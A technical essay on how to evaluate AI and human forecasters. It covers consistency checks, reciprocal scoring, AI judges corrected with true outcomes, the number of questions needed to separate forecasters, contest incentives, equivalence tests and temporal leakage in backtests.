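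For example, if a system forecast 0.70 in June and the price in August is 0.80, its provisional score is (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01. Its final score will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

If the price m is the event's true chance, the formula from the first section gives a forecast of p an expected final score of

(p − m)² + m(1 − m)

The provisional score is the first term, and the second, here 0.16, is the same for every forecaster. So when the price is right, the difference between two forecasters' provisional scores is the average difference to expect between their final scores, without the luck of a single outcome. Provisional scoring also reduces the bias towards events that happen early. In the example of 100 five-year questions, the 98 still open after a year should have prices of about 8%, so the forecaster who said 90% would get a poor provisional score of about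 0.67 on each.

When the price is wrong, a forecaster who knows better gets a worse provisional score. For example, if an event's true chance is 60% but the price stays at 40 cents, a forecast of 60% gets a worse provisional score than a forecast of 40%.

| Forecast | Provisional score | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

When the market price is wrong, a forecast that matches it gets a perfect provisional score, even if another forecast is more accurate. Provisional scores therefore can't show that a system is better than the market, and they favour systems that copy its prices.

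Prices predict outcomes well on average. Dominus found that on 3,175 resolved questions, the price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. Prices improve as news arrives, so a provisional score should become more reliable as the resolution date approaches. But many of these questions already had prices near 0% or 100%, so the averages are weak evidence of how accurate prices are when the outcome is in doubt. They are even weaker evidence for distant events. A trader who thinks a contract for 2040 is five cents too cheap may have to tie up her money for 14 years to collect the profit, so she may leave the price uncorrected.

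### Consistency checks

Some forecasts must be wrong whatever happens. If a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election, the probabilities add up to 120%, although only one party can win. Evaluators can detect this error immediately, even for an election decades away.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such errors by how much a trader could earn from them. It treats the forecasts as prices that a trader can change. If she moves the price of an event from F to p, she earns ln(p ÷ F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − F)) if it does not, with negative results being losses. In the example, assume one of the two parties must win. The trader moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. She loses 0.182 on the party that wins, because ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) = −0.182, and gains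 0.223 on the party that loses, because ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.223. She makes 0.041 whoever wins, and this guaranteed profit is the inconsistency score.

Forecasts are never perfectly consistent, so the researchers count a violation only when the score reaches 0.01, which is about the score for giving the two parties probabilities of 50% and 60%. Errors near 0% or 100% score higher. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total of 100% by ten points, but score about 0.057.

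The researchers used ten such rules. To see whether a model's consistency predicts its accuracy, they tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on questions from forecasting platforms and questions a language model had generated from news articles. All the events had resolved by September 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. The table gives the correlation between the models' inconsistency scores and their Brier scores for four of the rules. A positive number means less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

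| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is between P(A) + P(B) − 1 and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities worked best. A model breaks it if it gives A a 40% chance and B a 50% chance if A happens, but gives the two together a 35% chance instead of 20%. The rule's correlation of 0.92 is probably somewhat too high, because it was the best of ten rules in a test with few models. For some of the other rules, the less consistent models were more accurate on news questions.

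Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. A model's error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. Inconsistency on all ten rules combined correlated only slightly more strongly. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

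A system can also be perfectly consistent and have no ability to forecast. Answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks, but it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A program could pass all ten checks by treating every event as an independent coin toss and doing the arithmetic correctly. Its Brier score on simple questions would be 0.25, the same as if it always answered 50%.

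This is a serious weakness if developers train systems to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until they agreed with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Simple checks may also stop separating good systems from bad ones. On more than half of the questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong model in 2024, broke the rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. In August 2026, de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. The newest systems may still break more complicated rules.

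Paleka and colleagues tested questions that resolved within a few months, and they only suppose that their results extend to longer periods. To help test this, they published 3,000 consistency checks based on about 900 questions that resolve by 2028. The models they tested will be obsolete by then, but researchers could still use the models' recorded forecasts to test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

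### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions have answers that evaluators can never check. For example, nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 under a policy that the government did not adopt. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast.

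The method works if forecasters expect the other group to look for the truth, because a forecaster's own best estimate is then a good guess at what the others will say. But forecasters can also win by agreeing on an answer that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by switching alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and believe that careful research will lead them to the same answer, their only chance of winning is to do it too.

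Even honest, hard-working forecasters may have a reason to hide what they think. A forecaster who believes that the other group is too optimistic can score better by being too optimistic as well. If she finds an important article in an obscure language, she has reason to ignore it unless she expects the other group to find it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough of the group to change its median, so large groups help less than they seem to. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers need to keep membership secret.

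Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would soon be known, on subjects including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed on accuracy, another competed to get closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. The table gives each group's median error, scaled so that the average in the random-draw group is zero. Lower is better.

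| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

People rewarded for matching the superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome (p = 0.40), and more accurate than people with no incentive. On a second measure, which also scored how well people judged their own uncertainty, those rewarded for predicting the outcome did slightly better than those rewarded for matching (p = 0.03). So reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast carefully. But all ten questions resolved within four weeks, so the experiment does not show that superforecasters are worth matching on questions about the next century.

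The same doubt applies to grading AI systems this way. Alexander collected forecasts about respiratory infections in 2040 from two AI systems and a superforecaster. The forecasts were close together, so all three would do well under reciprocal scoring, even if they share a mistake. A system with a more accurate forecast than everyone else's would get the worst score. AI systems may be especially likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

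### Correcting a fast judge with a few true outcomes

Evaluators can also combine a fast, unreliable judge with a small number of true outcomes. Suppose they want to know what share of a coding agent's changes will go a year without needing a repair. An AI judge predicts that 70% of 1,000 new changes will. The evaluators also have 100 similar changes that are already a year old. The judge predicts that 72 of these needed no repair, but the true number is 60. The judge's prediction for these was 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 changes is 70 − 12 = 58%.

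Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues give the estimator as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

Here s̃ is the judge's grade and s is the true grade, each coded 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first sum covers the N outputs that only the judge has graded, and the second covers the n outputs with both grades. The estimate is correct on average, no matter how biased the judge is.

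It may still be imprecise. Its variance is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s̃ − s)/n

Having the judge grade more outputs shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how much the judge's errors vary from one output to another, and only collecting more true outcomes can reduce it. If the errors vary widely, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the plain average of the n true grades. Evaluators can avoid this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with little weight on the corrected one when the judge is poor.

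The correction assumes that the outputs with known outcomes are a random sample, but they often aren't when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If the agent's changes are only six months old, the evaluators may already know about some early failures, but no change can have lasted the full year yet. On a forecasting benchmark, the resolved questions are mostly short-range, and a judge may make quite different errors on long-range questions. Evaluators can choose a random sample in advance and wait for every outcome in it, but then the judge saves them no time.

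They also need new true outcomes for each system. For example, the Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to older systems' work on the Remote Labor Index, and the judge then scored newer systems' work far too high.

### How many true outcomes a judge can save

The judge's value depends on the correlation ρ between its grades and the true ones. With the best weighting and unlimited grades from the judge, n true outcomes are worth n ÷ (1 − ρ²) outcomes without a judge. For example, 100 true outcomes are worth about 133 if the correlation is 0.5 and about 526 if it is 0.9.

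Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right about the model's work no more often than the model is right about its task. This condition holds, for example, if the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. Evaluators with such a judge therefore need at least half as many true outcomes as they would without one.

| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong |
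|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 80 | 10 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 10 |

This judge catches every mistake, so all ten of its errors are rejections of right answers. That is the best possible split of ten errors, but half of the answers it rejects are still right, so a rejection is weak evidence of a mistake. Here ρ² is about 0.44, so 100 true outcomes combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 180 true outcomes alone.

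A judge that often agrees with the truth may still not help evaluators. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but gives the evaluators no information. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge can have any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%, and even no overall bias, without reducing the number of true labels evaluators need.

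The proof applies when true grades are either success or failure, the true outcomes are a random sample, the method is correct on average, and the judge is right at least half the time. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, the researchers proved the limit only for prediction-powered inference, after adjusting the probabilities to match how often the model is right. The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could make each true outcome worth up to four without the judge.

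Real savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, GPT-4's judgements came close to doubling the value of experts' labels for some models but never doubled it. When Llama-3.1 405B gave probabilities, the gain on MMLU increased but stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

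Evaluators can do better on tasks that are much easier to check than to perform. They can also use what they already know about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that uses the judge's rates of true and false approvals in the estimate and can let those rates differ between groups of outputs. Reliable information about the rates could reduce the need for new true outcomes, but rates measured on an older system may be wrong for a new one.

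## Chance in outcomes, and how many questions a comparison needs

Even a correctly recorded outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been exactly right, because three in ten such events don't happen. Evaluators see only whether the event happened, not how probable it was, so they have to judge a forecaster by her average score over many questions. Distinguishing two forecasters of similar skill takes a surprisingly large number of questions.

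### The gap between two forecasters

Suppose an event's true chance is 0.7. Clara says 0.7 and David says 0.6, so Clara is the better forecaster. Her lead on a question is David's Brier score minus hers.

| Outcome | Chance | Clara's score | David's score | Clara's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| It does not happen | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

Clara's average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. More generally, if she says a, he says b and the outcome is y, her lead is

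D = (b − y)² − (a − y)² = (b − a)(a + b − 2y)

The only random part is y, which has mean q (the true chance) and variance q(1 − q). The lead therefore has

mean = (b − q)² − (a − q)²

standard deviation = 2|a − b|√(q(1 − q))

Here the standard deviation is 2 × 0.1 × 0.458, or about 0.092, so the luck in a single question is about nine times as large as the difference in skill.

Luck averages out slowly. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of Clara's average lead, called its standard error, is 0.092 ÷ √n. Evaluators usually call a lead significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when two forecasters are equally good. For Clara to have an 80% chance of passing this test (80% power), her true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The number of questions is therefore

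n = (2.80 × standard deviation ÷ mean)² = (2.80 × 0.0917 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 660

With only 100 questions, David would have the better average about 12% of the time. The number of questions needed rises quickly as the two forecasts get closer.

| David's forecast | Clara's average lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 165 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 660 |
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 0.68 | 0.0004 | 16,500 |

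Halving the distance between the forecasts quarters the average lead but only halves the noise, so evaluators need four times as many questions.

These figures assume that Clara and David answer the same questions. If they answered separate sets, a surprising outcome would worsen only one of their scores, and each would need about 3,300 questions instead of 660, even if both sets were equally hard. FutureEval avoids this increase, and ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment reduces it.

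### What one season of FutureEval can show

The same calculation works for Metaculus' head-to-head scores. In spring 2026, the bots scored −1.25 against the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval of ±3.62 points. For a sample of this size, the interval extends 1.98 standard errors on each side, so the standard error was about 1.82. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.15 points on a single question.

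If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take (2.80 × 18.15 ÷ 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions. At three seasons a year, that is about 17 seasons, or more than five years, and both the bots and the Pros would have changed by then. A single season has only about a 10% chance of detecting a lead that small. One season is enough to reliably detect a lead of about five points, so it would easily have revealed the 20-point gap of mid-2025.

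The noise also varies between seasons. In the second quarter of 2025, the standard deviation was about 42 points per question. It was probably larger because the two teams disagreed more, which increases both the luck in a comparison and any real gap. For summer 2026, the figures from Wilson imply a standard error of about 3.2, well above spring's. If there were again about 100 questions, the standard deviation was about 32 points per question, and confirming a lead of 1.25 would take more than 5,000 questions.

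Combining the two seasons helps only a little. Giving more weight to the more precise season produces an average of about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

A team can do better on most questions and still be less accurate on average, so counting wins can mislead. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 will beat one who says 0.7 on 70% of such questions, yet her average Brier score will be worse, at 0.25 against 0.21. In spring, the Pros won 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance of winning each one. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins, so the average scores were close.

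### Questions that share the same luck

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Real events often have common causes. A war can raise oil prices, lower share prices and change an election, so one surprise can decide a dozen questions. If the leads on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average lead over n questions is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

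where σ is the standard deviation on one question. The n questions are then worth only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between questions | 100 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

If the correlation between questions is ρ, a set of any size gives evaluators no more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20.

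The relevant correlation is between one forecaster's leads over the other on different questions, and it depends on how the forecasters disagree as well as on how the events are linked. If Clara gives higher probabilities than David on two closely linked questions, she will probably be lucky or unlucky on both, but if she is higher on one and lower on the other, her luck will partly cancel out. The superforecasters' 2026 Senate forecasts fit the first, less favourable case, because they gave the Democrat a higher probability than the market did in several races.

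ForecastBench's dataset questions may also provide less information than the same number of independent questions, because a crisis in the first week can affect a question's answers for all later dates. In FutureEval, the 99 questions in the spring comparison all had full weight, and the usual interval treats them as independent. If the teams' disagreements had common causes, the real uncertainty is larger than 3.62 points.

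In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) studied how much correlation a contest can tolerate. If all the events always turn out the same way, a thousand of them provide no more information than one. If m events form separate blocks of b, and the events in each block always turn out the same way, they provide as much information as m ÷ b independent events. The researchers then allowed a less regular pattern, in which up to b events can strongly influence any given event, and all the others together can change its probability by less than a small amount c.

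In their example of local elections, races in the same state form a block because a popular ballot measure can bring the same voters to the polls, while c covers the national mood. The researchers proved that a suitable contest can still select a forecaster close to the best, but the number of events required grows with b². Blocks of five would require 25 times as many events as no blocks.

The proof also requires c to be very small. It guarantees a winner whose average Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's only if the results of all the races in other states change a candidate's chance of winning any one race by less than half a percentage point. A national swing can change that chance by much more in a close race, so the guarantee would not cover an ordinary election night.

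### Why contests reward gambling

Chance distorts a comparison more when only first place counts. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on one event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she forecasts 0 or 1, her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

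Contestants exploit this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball. He modelled each team's chances and what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A forecaster who does this spends effort predicting other forecasters instead of the events, and the organiser gets less honest forecasts.

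Asking more questions does not solve the problem if the questions all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the other coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The hidden coin represents a presidential election, and the others represent questions about politics afterwards. The table gives each forecaster's expected logarithmic score per flip, here written so that higher (closer to zero) is better.

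| Forecast of heads on every flip | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (gambles on heads) | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 (gambles on tails) | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because in each one a gambler has guessed right. She wins about 14% of ten-flip contests, the ones where heads and tails come out even. With 100 flips she wins about 4% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Adding questions reduces the effect of luck in the individual flips, but not in the hidden coin.

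This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody gambles on purpose. If evaluators test many models with different biases, some will happen to be overconfident in the right direction, and the top-ranked model will probably look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models bet consistently on one version of the future, since their forecasts often contradict one another.

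Even without such bets, the order at the top of a leaderboard can be mostly luck. In the spring bot tournament, the ten leading bots had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. If ten equally skilled bots had that much uncertainty and their luck were independent, their scores would typically spread over about 6.7 points, more than the 5.7 points that separated the actual ten. On ForecastBench, which has a similar problem on a larger scale, Dominus found 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market price. If none of them had a real advantage over it, about two would still look significantly better by chance, and that matches the number that did.

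Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that an event like the 2024 election affects only one of them. Over ten periods, each with its own hidden coin, a gambler would have to guess at least eight coins correctly to beat the honest forecaster. The chance of that is about 5%, compared with 50% for a single period, but on a leaderboard with 100 independent gamblers, about five would still be expected to succeed.

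### Contest rules that reward honesty

Another approach is to change the rule for choosing the contest's winner. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule that picks the winner without randomness can always make honesty the single best strategy. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but the number of possible results is finite, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as honest ones.

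They therefore propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is 1 minus the Brier score. Under this rule, Alice no longer has a reason to exaggerate.

| | Wins if the event happens | Wins if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.5) | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
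| Bob (0.9) | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie (0.1) | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

Even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning this lottery is at most 2 ÷ n, or about 0.7% in a tournament with 274 bots, like FutureEval's in summer 2026. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. However, this method encourages honesty only if forecasters regard the events as independent, a condition the single lottery doesn't require.

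The version with many lotteries also needs a number of events roughly proportional to n log n. In 2021, Frongillo and colleagues found a method that needs fewer events. It gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to exp(η × total score). If η is small, a small change in a forecast has little effect on the chance of winning, so forecasters gain little by exaggerating. They may still misreport slightly, but the number of events needed grows only with log n, the same rate as if everyone were honest.

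For honest forecasters, the researchers proved that picking the highest total score is enough if there are at least

2 × ln(n ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

independent events. The winner's expected Brier score is then within ε of the best forecaster's, except with probability δ. For 100 forecasters and δ = 5%, this comes to about 1,520 events if ε is 0.1 and 152,000 if ε is 0.01. Raising the number of forecasters to 10,000 adds only about 60%. The formula has to cover the worst possible case, so most contests would need fewer events, but precision is clearly much more expensive than extra entrants.

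AI developers would probably not accept a leaderboard that chooses its winner by lottery. Readers would look at the underlying scores anyway, and a developer who wanted publicity would still have a reason to gamble for the highest one. Publishing scores with their margins of error, and not ranking systems whose scores are too close to separate, would reduce that incentive without a lottery.

### No significant difference is not equality

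The July 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute did not establish that AI systems had matched superforecasters, but by November Alexander was citing them as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance. A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few questions to detect one. An evaluator who compared a mediocre system with superforecasters on ten questions would usually find no significant difference.

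An equivalence test requires evaluators to show that any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one to rule out that the system is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Each test allows a 5% error, so in practice they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin on both sides. With too few questions, the interval is wide and the system fails, so a small test no longer makes equality easier to claim.

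FutureEval's spring result has a 90% interval from −4.3 to 1.8, so the bots and the Pros would count as equivalent with a margin of five points, but not with a margin of three. Summer's score was closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its 90% interval, from about −5.6 to 5.0, is too wide to pass even with a margin of five.

The next table shows how many questions an equivalence test would need for an 80% chance of success if the teams were exactly equal and the spread stayed at spring's 18.15 points. The second column shows what each margin means when the Pros give the actual outcome a 50% chance.

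| Margin | Bots' probability at the lower limit | Questions needed | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 47.6% | 113 | 1.1 |
| 3 points | 48.5% | 314 | 3.2 |
| 2 points | 49.0% | 706 | 7.1 |
| 1 point | 49.5% | 2,820 | 28 |

ForecastBench's results on market questions are further from establishing equality. Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047, and combining the intervals Dominus gives for each puts the 90% interval for that lead at about −0.016 to 0.025. To call them equivalent, evaluators would have to treat a difference of 0.025 as unimportant, but the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025 was only 0.020. Scoring Cassi alone on more questions would not narrow the interval much, because the superforecasters have forecasts on so few resolved questions.

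The right margin depends on how people will use the forecasts. A trader might care about a difference of one point, because she can profit from small errors in a price. A charity choosing between a cheap AI forecast and an expensive team of superforecasters might accept a slightly worse forecast. It would need only the half of the equivalence test that rules out a much worse system. The spring result already rules out, at the 5% level, a deficit of more than about 4.3 points for the team of bots relative to the Pros.

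## How the answer can reach a model before it is tested

Backtests can supply many of the questions needed for a precise comparison, because evaluators can draw on years of resolved events. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't prevent temporal leakage, in which a model has access to information from after the forecast date. Xu and colleagues distinguish between leakage through the model's training data and leakage through the material it receives during the test. A question's wording, or its inclusion in the test, can also reveal the answer.

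### Training data and system prompts

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, but Paleka and colleagues point out that a model may know about events after its cutoff. The date may cover only the main stage of training on general text and leave out later tuning on users' preferences, which can add newer facts. Jozefiak (2026), in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, found published cutoffs for only 10 of 20 current models.

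OpenAI gives a cutoff of October 2023 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. The meeting was not officially public until 8 November, but newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, so the model may have guessed.

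A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, can also add facts from after the model's cutoff. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Evaluators can estimate where a model's knowledge ends by quizzing it on dated events. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about such events and looked for the point where their error rates rose. GPT-5.4's results matched its published cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but its results suggested that its knowledge extended no further than that of models with a January cutoff. Such a quiz can't rule out later knowledge, because training data contain relatively little about the last few months before a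 cutoff. A model may fail most questions about those months but still answer correctly about the few major events that forecasting questions tend to cover.

Telling a model to pretend that it is still, say, 2022 does not reliably restore its earlier state of knowledge, according to two studies cited in *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). It is safer to exclude questions that opened before the cutoff. In *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy without search fell from 69.2% to 52.7% when these questions were excluded, though they may also have been easier.

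### Search engines with date filters

Most AI forecasters search for news, so a backtest also has to keep later web pages away from them. Evaluators often do this with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested two such filters on resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they used the filters to request pages from before the question opened and collected about 100.

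| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

An AI judge graded the pages, and it agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample, so the percentages are approximate.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later facts got past the filters:

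- **Edited pages.** For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** A 2016 article contained nothing new itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page labelled as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
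- **Missing events.** For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. It listed no war, so a model could infer that none had happened.

Pages for older questions are more likely to contain later information, because they have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

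These leaks can greatly improve a score. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the most revealing ones. The test included only questions with such a page, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Even a correctly dated page can leak information by ranking high in search results. Search engines rank old pages with today's software, which may reflect what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. That date had no special link to American politics until rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19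 pandemic. An AI forecaster that saw these results could infer that the institute would become important.

The researchers can't prove why the search engine chose these pages. For comparison, they searched pages from before 2022 for "October 7" and for "June 18". The search for "October 7" returned several articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. None of the results for "June 18" mentioned the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that date in 1815.

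### Questions that reveal their own answers

The fact that a question appears in a backtest can reveal its answer, even to a system with no later documents. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so evaluators could have used the question in a 2025 backtest. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a Yes by the time of the test. A system with information that it was being backtested in 2025 could therefore deduce that the answer was No.

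Systems often do know the real date. Shankar notes that OpenAI adds it to every request that programs send to its recent models.

The same reasoning can also show that an answer is Yes. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues published a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody could confirm a No until 2036, so the question could be in the dataset only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early like this. In another dataset, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that date.

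If a system with an average Brier score of 0.20 worked out the answers to even a tenth of the questions, its score would improve to 0.18. That gain is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench in October 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which evaluators could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. This rule excludes the questions about Queen Elizabeth and Sudan, but also leaves fewer long-range questions.

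Forecasting platforms don't produce enough questions for many backtests, so some researchers have language models write more from later news articles. News mostly covers things that happened. A question in Daily Oracle, a dataset made this way, asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the details suggest that the answer is Yes.

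Questions generated from news articles also leave out some reasonable ones. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a model working from their articles is unlikely to generate a question about its revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could have asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from Daily Oracle, without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the later yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's appendix instead gives up to 80% for questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%.

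Researchers can add altered copies of each question that resolve the other way, so that Yes is no longer the safe guess. This only partly fixes the problem, because the copies are as oddly specific as the originals. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit that the estimate is subjective.

### What a live evaluation prevents

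A live evaluation prevents all of these leaks, provided the outcome is still unknown when the system submits its forecast. But an event can end before its official resolution date. Ma and colleagues found such a case in their backtest, which let models read pages dated up to the day before each question's recorded resolution. For a question about a race in Monaco, those pages included a report of the race. A live evaluation with the same mistaken date would have accepted forecasts after the race had finished.

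An event could also happen in the ten days between ForecastBench's choice of questions and the deadline for forecasts. A system would then only have to find the news. On market questions, the difficulty adjustment limits the benefit, because the market price would also have moved close to the right answer by the deadline.

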